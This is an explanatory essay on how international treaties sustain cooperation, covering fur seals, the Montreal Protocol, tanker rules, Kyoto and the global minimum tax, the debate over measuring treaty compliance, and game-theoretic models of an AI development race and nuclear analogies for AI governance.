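Once seven other countries have joined, a country that joins gets 8 from the cuts and 7 from trade, minus a cost of 5, for a total of 10. If it stays out, it gets 7 from the cuts and 2 from trade with the other two outsiders, for a total of 9. Joining is therefore the better choice, and each later member has a stronger reason to join. But it is also stable for no country to join, because all ten then get 9 from trade, and a country that joined alone would fall to −4. The trade rule has turned the decision to join into a stag hunt with a tipping point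 at seven members.

An entry threshold can get countries past that point. If the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it, a country risks nothing by ratifying early. A threshold of seven would be too low, because the seven members would get only 8 each. A threshold of ten would let any single country block the treaty and demand concessions for ratifying it.

The members also have to be willing to enforce the rule. If nine countries have joined and one hasn't, each member gives up trade worth 1 to punish the outsider, and may prefer to make an exception. Barrett thinks the threat is most credible when trade with outsiders would undermine the treaty itself. Suppose open trade would let polluting factories move to the outsider, which economists call leakage, and each member would lose 2 as a result. Keeping the ban then leaves each member better off by 1.

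The same penalty can also deter members from cheating. At worst, a member that cheats behaves as if it had never joined, so Barrett reasons that a penalty big enough to keep countries in the treaty is also big enough to make them comply. This works only if the other members can detect the cheating.

### Fur seals

In the late nineteenth century, Canadian, American and Japanese crews hunted fur seals in the open North Pacific. The seals bred on a few islands, mainly the Pribilofs in Alaska. On land, hunters could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females. At sea they killed whatever they could hit, including nursing females, whose pups then starved, and they failed to recover many of the seals they shot. Baker, Wilke and Baltzo (1970), in *The Northern Fur Seal*, put the catch at sea between 1879 and 1909 at almost a million skins and report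 that 60% to 80% were from females.

A country that held back would only have left more seals for the others. The United States tried seizing Canadian ships, but in 1893 an international tribunal rejected its claim to control the Bering Sea and drew up rules to protect the herd. The rules failed and hunting at sea increased, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*. One weakness was that they bound only Britain and the United States, so Japanese crews could hunt in waters closed to Canadians.

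In 1911 Britain (for Canada), Japan, Russia and the United States, all four countries with a stake in the seals, signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. It banned hunting at sea north of the 30th parallel, except by indigenous people in canoes without firearms. The countries that owned breeding islands could still hunt on land, but had to share the skins. The United States and Russia each gave 15% of theirs to Canada and 15% to Japan, and Japan gave 10% to each of the other three. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each at the start, as an advance on future skins. Without the advance, the countries that gave up most of their hunting would have waited years for the herd to recover before they benefited much.

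Members could import a fur seal skin only if it carried an official mark showing that it came from a legal hunt on land. Most skins from the Pribilofs were sold in London, so with Britain in the treaty, a crew sailing under an outsider's flag would have struggled to find a buyer. Barrett (2003) devotes a chapter to the case, *The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation*. In the lecture slides *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, Barrett credits the treaty with banning hunting at sea, redistributing the catch, enforcing participation and compliance, and deterring newcomers.

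According to NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961), the Pribilof herd grew from about 200,000 to an estimated 1.5 million in about 40 years, which works out to about 5% a year. By 1970 the United States was taking 50,000 to 65,000 skins a year. Canada and Japan each received 15% of them, or about 7,500 to 9,750, without having to send out ships.

The treaty was not the only cause of the recovery. Hunting on land had also been excessive, and the four countries suspended it for several years after 1911. Shirnina, in *The Fur Seals of Early American Alaska*, explains that the American government had allowed 100,000 kills a year because it believed there were 4.7 million seals, when the true number was closer to one million. The ban at sea probably mattered more, though, because the companies that hunted on the Pribilofs had to spare females and crews at sea did not.

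Japan gave notice in October 1940 that it would leave the fur seal treaty, which ended a year later. By then Japan was fighting in China and heading for war with the United States, so its share of the sealskins can't have mattered much. From 1956 the United States itself damaged the herd by killing more than 300,000 females in the hope of raising the yield. Roppel (1984), in *Management of Northern Fur Seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981*, records that the harvest of males fell instead, though biologists could not prove why.

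### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs and similar chemicals, and they later tightened the limits into a phase-out. The treaty could take effect only when at least 11 members, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. It met that threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

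The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gives the amended text of the trade rules. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. The article also bans imports from non-members of products that contain CFCs. A non-member can escape the bans by obeying the limits and reporting its data, so the bans target free riding rather than refusal to sign. When members add a new chemical to the treaty, any state that does not accept the new limits counts as a non-member for that chemical, so countries face the same pressure each time the treaty becomes stricter.

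The threat to ban imports from non-members was believable because a ban protected members' own companies. If members had cut their own production but kept buying from outsiders, the factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem known as leakage. Governments also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. Experts judged this impracticable, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

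Trade penalties alone would have treated poorer countries unfairly. Suppose one of the ten countries in the earlier example gains nothing from a cleaner sea. Before the treaty, it gets 9 from trade. Once the other nine have joined, it gets nothing if it stays out and 4 if it joins, because it keeps the 9 from trade but pays 5 for its own cuts. It will therefore join, but it ends up 5 worse off than before the treaty. If the other nine pay for its cuts, they spend about 0.56 each and gain 1 each.

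The Montreal Protocol already gave developing countries extra time to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to cover those countries' compliance costs. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, since both had stayed out when the treaty had only the trade penalties and the extra time. Barrett points out that the fund created a second cooperation problem, because the rich countries now had to make one another pay.

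Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and members have not had to use the trade ban against an outsider. This makes the ban's effect hard to measure, because it would have gone unused whether the threat worked or was never needed. Russia's case is a more direct test. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, other members threatened, more implicitly than openly, to restrict its trade, and Barrett judges that the threat worked.

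He also acknowledges that the problem was unusually easy to solve. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements, so it is unclear how far they would have switched without a treaty.

The best measure of progress is the amount of chlorine and bromine from these chemicals in the air, which NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found was still falling. The size of the ozone hole over Antarctica in any one year is a much poorer measure. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to a strong polar vortex, the ring of cold winds around Antarctica,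 and reports that the ozone layer is still on course to recover later this century.

The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Emissions from these exempt uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*).

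### The return of CFC-11

The treaty required its members to stop producing CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, by 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen faster each year, as old foam and refrigerators had less of it left to release. In 2018 scientists reported that the decline had slowed. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which meant that someone was making the chemical again.

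Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped find the source. When the wind blew from eastern China, the air contained more CFC-11 than before. Researchers ran weather models backwards and traced about half of the global increase, possibly more, to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from an environmental group had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

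China's government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. Axios' *UN report* (2023) calls the decline since 2018 significant and reports that the ozone layer is back on course to recover within four decades.

Foreign scientists detected the violation without entering China, but it took them about six years. The delay did limited damage because ozone responds slowly to a few years of extra emissions. The violators seem to have been private companies, so the Chinese government could correct the problem without changing its own policy. If the government had ordered the production itself, the other members would have had to decide whether to restrict trade with one of the world's largest economies.

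### Oil from tankers

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage. Before loading again, crews pumped the water out, along with the oil left in the tanks. A 1954 treaty limited how much oil this water could contain when discharged near coasts. Amendments in 1969 limited a tanker's total oil discharge on each voyage to 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, so a ship that could carry 150,000 tons of oil could discharge 10 tons.

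Inspectors could seldom prove a violation, because crews could discharge oil at night, far from land, and it was rarely clear which ship had left a slick. On the high seas, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and many countries had little interest in prosecuting. If an illegal discharge saved a ship's owner $10,000 and the owner faced a 1% chance of conviction and a $5,000 fine, the expected penalty would have been only $50.

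The 1973 and 1978 rules known together as MARPOL also regulated how ships were built and equipped. Large new tankers needed separate tanks for seawater, so that it never touched the oil. Many existing tankers could instead install equipment that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil, which left less residue. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had the required tanks or equipment, and could detain a ship that didn't. A day's delay cost an owner far more than a typical fine for discharging oil.

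In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared limits on how much oil tankers could discharge with rules on the equipment they had to carry. Many tankers continued to exceed the discharge limits, but by the end of 1991 well over 90% had the required equipment. The comparison is persuasive because both rules applied to the same industry at about the same time, and owners obeyed the more expensive one. High oil prices gave them a reason to wash tanks with crude oil, since they could sell the oil they saved. But owners of new ships also installed separate seawater tanks, which brought no such benefit.

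The equipment rule also made compliance easier to arrange, because an owner had to decide only once, when ordering the ship, while a discharge limit depended on what a crew did on every voyage. To comply with the equipment rule, the owner needed the cooperation of a shipyard, an insurer and a private society that certified the ship's construction.

Staying out of MARPOL gave a country's shipowners little advantage, because members applied the rules to every ship that entered their ports. The pressure to comply had a tipping point, because a tanker can trade elsewhere if two ports in ten refuse to admit it but is hard to hire out if eight do. MARPOL could take effect only once at least 15 states, together holding half of the world's merchant shipping, had ratified it, and it came into force in 1983. After a series of accidents in the winter of 1976–77, the United States also helped by threatening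 to impose its own equipment rules on ships entering its ports if other countries would not agree to stricter ones.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set rich countries a target of cutting their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012, and set no limits for developing countries. It also could not take effect until 55 countries had joined, including rich countries responsible for 55% of the rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, but it had no penalty for staying out.

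With no penalty for staying out, the threshold gave bargaining power to the countries that held out. The United States, with 36% of those emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Canada and Japan then demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests in return for ratifying. Russia, with 17%, could now block the treaty alone. It ratified in 2004, months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia could also meet its limit without effort, because after the collapse of Soviet industry its emissions in 2005 were nearly 29% below the 1990 level.

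Members that missed their targets faced a penalty they could avoid. A country that emitted 100 tons too much had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But each country had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could insist on a limit 130 tons higher and lose nothing. It could also exceed the new limit or leave the treaty. In 2005, Canada's emissions were 25% above their 1990 level, while its target was 6% below that level. In 2011 it announced its withdrawal, which took effect before the members settled their accounts.

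All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol eventually met their targets for 2008 to 2012, though some did so by buying surplus permits from others, and the financial crisis helped by cutting industrial output. Barrett had expected some of them to fall short, but the result still fits his wider argument, since the countries with the most to lose from compliance either never joined or left. The treaty was undemanding, so full compliance is weak evidence that it changed anything. The limits for the following period became legally binding on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

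Adding Montreal's trade ban to Kyoto would have been hard. Every product involves some greenhouse gas emissions, and two identical steel beams can have very different emissions depending on the source of the electricity used to make them. Broad trade penalties would also hurt the countries imposing them and could start a trade war. Barrett therefore recommended separate agreements for particular gases and industries. The European Union has since moved in that direction by charging importers for the emissions from producing a few goods, including steel, cement and aluminium, from January 2026.

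The Montreal Protocol offers some support for the approach, because many CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. A 2007 study that Barrett cites found that the protocol had already cut greenhouse emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. In 2016 its members added limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The limits cover poor countries as well as rich ones, and the trade ban applies to HFCs too. In 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, but in 2022 it approved the HFC limits by 69 to 27. American chemical companies wanted to sell replacements for HFCs, so the trade ban was not the only reason for the approval.

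### The global minimum tax

Governments also compete by cutting the taxes that multinational companies pay. Suppose a company can report a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 25% or in one that taxes it at 5%. If the company moves the profit from the first country to the second, the first loses 25 in tax and the second gains 5.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. If a country charges only 5%, the company's home country can collect the missing 10%. If the home country does not, other countries where the company does business can. Moving profit there no longer brings the company's tax below 15%, so the low-tax country attracts no profit by charging 5% and does better to charge 15% and collect the difference itself.

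Members collect revenue when they enforce this rule, so they do not have to sacrifice anything as they would with a trade ban. Each could write the same rule into its own law without a new treaty. Most EU countries began applying it in 2024. Several low-tax countries raised their own rates in response, and even Bermuda introduced a 15% tax on the profits of large multinationals in 2025.

The United States never adopted the rules. Its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits is based on the average rate they pay across countries. A company that earns 100 in a country with a 30% tax and 100 in one with no tax pays 15% on average, and may owe nothing more at home. Under the international rules, it would owe another 15 on the untaxed profit.

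In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that collected such top-ups from American companies. The threat changed the payoffs for countries enforcing the minimum, because a government that could collect 10 from an American company would not do so if retaliation cost it 15. In June the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the tax. In January 2026 a wider group of more than 140 countries accepted the arrangement, under which neither foreign governments nor the United States would apply the international top-up to profits that American companies earn in third countries.

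Despite the exemption, a country can still charge American companies a 15% minimum on profits they earn within its borders, and many countries do. But if it stops, no other country will collect the difference under the international rules. A country that hosts mostly American companies therefore has a reason to lower its rate again, especially if it expects its neighbours to do so first. Governments in Europe and Asia also have to explain to their own multinationals why American competitors can partly avoid a rule that those multinationals must follow.

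## How much a historical case can prove

High compliance does not prove that a treaty works, as the Kyoto Protocol showed. Suppose 100 countries consider a limit on some pollutant, and 60 would stay below it anyway. If those 60 sign and the other 40 don't, every member complies and every outsider exceeds the limit, even though the treaty hasn't changed any country's emissions.

This is the selection problem. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers have to compare what its members did with what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe and researchers can only estimate. Selection can also hide an effect, as it may have done with American states' strict liability laws for toxic spills.

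### Enforcement or management

In the early 1990s many international lawyers believed that treaties worked well with little enforcement. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gave reasons to expect this. Governments have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every commitment, and their officials are used to following rules. States also help write the treaties they sign, usually after long bargaining between their own ministries, so the terms already reflect their interests.

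In this view, most violations are not deliberate. A treaty's wording may be unclear, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the economy may change in ways the government can't control. The remedies are to settle disputes over meaning, offer technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct easier to see. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

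Chayes and Chayes admit that the general tendency to comply is an assumption. They point out that nobody could measure it, because nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also acknowledge that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

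Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and in a district that made no cuts. The numbers are about the same, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn. Their argument about treaties has the same form:

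1. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break.
2. Most treaties therefore ask for only a small change from what states would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of this change the depth of cooperation.
3. When each state would gain by cheating on the others, a deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting and needs a heavier punishment to hold it together.
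4. Shallow treaties would therefore show high compliance and little punishment even if deep ones could not survive without enforcement.
5. So the good record of existing treaties is no evidence that deeper ones can do without enforcement.

The third premise follows from the arithmetic of repeated games. Suppose a mutual arms cut of size x is worth 4x to each side in every round, and cheating brings a one-time extra gain of x². With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 1, but a cut of 20 needs eight rounds. Even permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut larger than 36. In the tariff model that Downs and colleagues use, two periods of punishment support a tariff cut of 5%, and the threat of endless punishment supports a cut of at most about 37%.

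The historical evidence for the second premise is mixed. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, mostly froze the number of land-based missile launchers. The next one, signed in 1979, left room for the permitted number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The INF Treaty and START made real cuts, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as deep cooperation because the Soviet system that would have kept building the weapons was collapsing. Their doubt is fair, but it makes the premise harder to test, since any deep treaty between changing governments can be dismissed on the same grounds.

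Trade offers better evidence because its rules became stricter over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. As the argument predicts, governments strengthened enforcement when they agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s. They set up the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

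Downs and colleagues' naval evidence is weaker. They list deliberate violations of the Washington treaty, including overweight Japanese and Italian cruisers, which neither unclear wording nor poverty can explain. But they also count the battleship Yamato as a violation, though Japan began building it only after the limits had lapsed.

Both schools claim the oil tanker rules as a success. Supporters of management stress that equipment was easier to check than discharges at sea, while Downs and colleagues emphasize that a ship without the equipment could be stuck in port, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since detention deters owners only if inspectors can find the violation. The schools disagree about how often states are tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are rare in the areas that treaties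 cover, and that nobody can settle this by observing governments' payoffs directly.

### Four estimates of one commitment

Statistics can help when many states have faced the same choice. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, which obliges them to let people buy foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current expenses. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes violations. A state can't formally withdraw its acceptance. If accepting still changes what governments do, the commitment itself is probably the reason.

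In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) followed 133 countries for an average of 20 years. After allowing for economic conditions, she estimated that a typical country had an 87% chance of restricting payments if it had not made the commitment and a 69% chance if it had. The gap was widest, at 27 percentage points, two years after a country last restricted payments, and almost vanished by the sixth year. Simmons thought governments complied to protect their reputation with investors. They were also much more likely to break the rule when their neighbours did.

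von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at the same countries before they signed. Over roughly the last four years before signing, the share that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31%. By then they were behaving just like countries that had already signed. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed their restrictions, so the treaty may have been picking out countries that had already reformed.

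Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing the two groups won't show whether it works. Governments already inclined to comply with a treaty tend to be the ones that sign, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. Her statistical model estimated the decision to sign and later behaviour together, to allow for unmeasured factors such as a government's commitment to free markets. In that model, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

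Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both attract governments that mean to comply and hold them to their word when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Governments may even reform early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for those reforms.

They also showed that most of the gap between the two estimates came from how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction, and little of it from selection. When Simmons's model used von Stein's treatment of time, with no correction for selection, it gave an effect of 12.4 points, almost the same as von Stein's. This weakens von Stein's explanation, but the original figure is still doubtful because it fell by about half after one reasonable change.

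Simmons and Hopkins made a new estimate by pairing countries that signed with countries that did not but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in many other ways. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of 66 signings. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, though the true figure could plausibly be from 4 to 43. Matching can make countries alike only in ways that have been measured.

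Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, went back to modelling the unmeasured influences, with looser assumptions than von Stein's. They estimated an average effect on signatories of about 6 points, lasting at least ten years. Countries that had not signed would have had to change their behaviour nearly twice as much, which is a sign of screening. In simulations with a hidden influence, estimates from matching were off by at least 40%, and estimates from their method by no more than 7%. But they designed the simulations around the problem their method solves.

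So four analyses of much the same data put the effect of one promise between 6 and 27 points, some measuring its peak and others its average. All found some effect, and the later work supports both screening and constraint. Governments also change after they sign, and a later study by Warren and others found that a government's shift to the left or right affected whether it complied. Arms control has far fewer than 133 countries to compare, so any estimate of what a single arms treaty achieved must be much less certain.

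### Would CFC use have fallen anyway?

Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol, often cited as a treaty that worked, among the shallow treaties. They point out that most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. In a 1994 paper and a 1997 article, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler asked whether those cuts were consistent with voluntary behaviour, where each country cuts only as far as its own benefit covers the cost. In the 1994 paper, which Downs and colleagues quote, they concluded that the treaty recorded reductions that "polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish" and might be more a symbol than a real case of cooperation.

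The timing of the cuts does not show whether the treaty caused them, because companies that expected limits had good reason to switch early. Simmons and Hopkins made the same point about the IMF. Some cuts came before anyone was negotiating limits, and these are better evidence of voluntary behaviour. The United States, for example, banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret, because rich countries could afford to cut more on their own but the treaty also required more of them.

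Voluntary behaviour does not explain the later cuts well. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, far short of the eventual phase-out. China and India waited for the treaty's fund for developing countries before joining, and some Chinese foam makers later returned to CFC-11 to save money, so complying still had a cost. The treaty probably contributed little to the first cuts in rich countries but a good deal to the complete phase-out.

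### Nuclear precedents for AI

Only some possible agreements were ever made, and writers on AI choose their examples from those. They choose nuclear agreements especially often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 English-language works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, found by searching academic databases, preprints and the web. The works covered the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

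Hatz found that many of these works do not treat nuclear institutions as models to copy. Some borrow concepts instead. One group of authors, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals deter each other by threatening to disable AI facilities. Other works look to nuclear history for warnings, or cite bold proposals from the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously.

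The proposal that drew the most criticism was an IAEA for AI. Critics object that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is harder to track than uranium, and that AI changes faster than institutions do. Private companies also lead AI development, and governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of the bomb after Hiroshima. Some writers would control advanced chips instead, as governments control nuclear material. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and someone who steals a trained model can copy it, which has no nuclear equivalent.

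Hatz argues that such differences do not make the analogy useless, and can even be instructive. This is right for some uses. A borrowed concept only has to be clear, and a 1946 proposal is enough to show that an idea was once proposed. But a warning that something will fail is a claim about causes, and it needs the same evidence as a claim that something will work. The 1946 Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Different scholars in the review blame its failure on Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, secrecy, American domestic politics, or Soviet suspicion that it would lock in an American lead. Because these explanations all concern a single failure, it is hard to know which mistake to avoid.

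The review has its own selection problem because it left out works that made no recommendations for AI. It would have excluded a historian's study that found no guidance for AI in the nuclear record, so its sample will tend to make the analogy look useful.

Other critics object to comparing the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, rather than the institutions. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford University, calls the nuclear comparison "misleadingly simple" and suggests nuclear winter as a closer parallel than nuclear war. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The analogy matters less when AI is used in nuclear command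 systems, where experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) saw considerable room for policies to reduce the risks.

### Limits that failed

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, whose work Hatz covers, propose limiting specific military uses of AI where states want a limit and can check it. A few past successes are a poor guide to when those conditions hold, as the history of poison gas shows. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned shells designed to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used gas five months later. In the Second World War, under a broader ban, both sides in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains that restraint at least as well as the ban does, but someone who studied only the second war might credit the ban.

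Rules for submarines failed in both world wars. A 1936 agreement required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this could be rammed or shelled, so a captain who obeyed risked his own crew. Germany soon abandoned the rule, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule was clear, but countries gained too little from restraint to keep following it in a war.

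### A test for precedents

A historical case is useful evidence about AI if it meets four conditions:

1. **Same game.** The players must rank the outcomes in the same order. An inspection system that ended a prisoner's dilemma is no guide to a deadlock like the one that ended the naval limits in 1936.
2. **Known mechanism.** It should be clear which payoff or belief the institution changed. For tankers it was the cost of a day in port, which owners could calculate.
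3. **Plausible counterfactual.** Something has to stand in for the world without the institution. The tanker rules are strong here, because the same owners broke one rule and obeyed another. The INF Treaty is weaker, because Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending anyway.
4. **Failures counted.** Suppose ten arms agreements held, and nine of them had inspectors. That looks like a strong case for inspection until one learns that ten other agreements collapsed, and that nine of those had inspectors too.

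## What game an AI race is

Rivals racing to build advanced AI may be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, and each game needs a different remedy. Researchers have built several formal models to find out which game it is, but their answers differ, mainly because nobody can measure how likely a rushed system is to cause a catastrophe or how much winning is worth.

### Trading safety for speed

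*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a race in which each team can gain speed by skimping on safety. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Several later models build on this one.

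Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance at a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, is 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if they don't care who wins. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If e were 0.5 instead, the two teams would take full precautions.

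Information can increase the risk. If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill take full precautions. If each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 33%, because weak teams take fewer precautions to keep up. If everyone's skill is public, the risk is 42%, because closely matched teams take fewer precautions to get ahead. Extra rivals usually raise the risk too. But when teams know only their own skill and μ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, since a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat four others.

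*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the state with the highest score does not always win. With luck included, openness makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close. In this model, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

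The paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed Soviet boasts about long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. But these cases were chosen to fit the model, and the missile case fits only in part. By 1961 Washington knew that the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, yet the United States had built more than 1,000 by 1965.

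### When restraint is stable

Armstrong and colleagues' model limits how bad a disaster can be compared with winning. A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, drops this limit. It is about whether to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

Let W be the value of winning, |D| the size of the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance of a catastrophe if one side builds. If neither side builds, each gets 0, so R is 0. A side that builds alone gets T = (1 − p)W − p|D| on average. This is worse than restraint when

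p > W / (W + |D|)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

Suppose winning has a payoff of 10, losing to a rival has a payoff of −10, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −90 for each side. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. In the last column, losing has a payoff of −2 instead of −10.

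| | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 2%, milder defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build alone (T)** | 5 | −10 | 8 |
| **Neither builds (R)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both build (P)** | −4.5 | −18 | 2.1 |
| **Only the rival builds (S)** | −14 | −26 | −3.8 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |

Once the chance of catastrophe passes the threshold, mutual restraint is stable, but neither side can safely rely on it. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, a side should hold back only if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will too. At 11%, just past the threshold, it needs to be about 90% sure.

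*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that states are in a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from the case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival might attack a state's project before it was finished. An AI able to overpower armies would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and even a controlled one would give a few people enormous power within their own country. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

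In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Holding back is then the better choice if a state is just over 11% sure that its rival will do the same, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But they take no position on how likely loss of control is. If a leader expects superintelligence to be decisive, and also expects to control it and deter an attack, it would still prefer to race alone.

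They also give an example in which the United States builds superintelligence despite the danger. It believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build if it does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as being as disastrous as losing control, it builds. It would not build if inspections brought the chance of China building below 10%.

### Relaxing the assumptions

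The main assumptions of the essay's model are that there is one winner, that a catastrophe harms both sides equally, and that the rivals are equally likely to win.

If there is a single winner, only the first superintelligence can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each side's system carries its own 20% risk. If both build, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 36%, and each side's payoff falls from −18 to −32.4. A side that holds back while its rival builds still gets −26, so restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither side needs assurance that the other will hold back. With these numbers, this holds whenever each system's risk is above about 11%.

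If a catastrophe would harm the builder less than it would harm its rival, the builder has less reason to stop. If the builder expected to lose 45 instead of 90, its threshold for stopping would rise from 10% to 18%.

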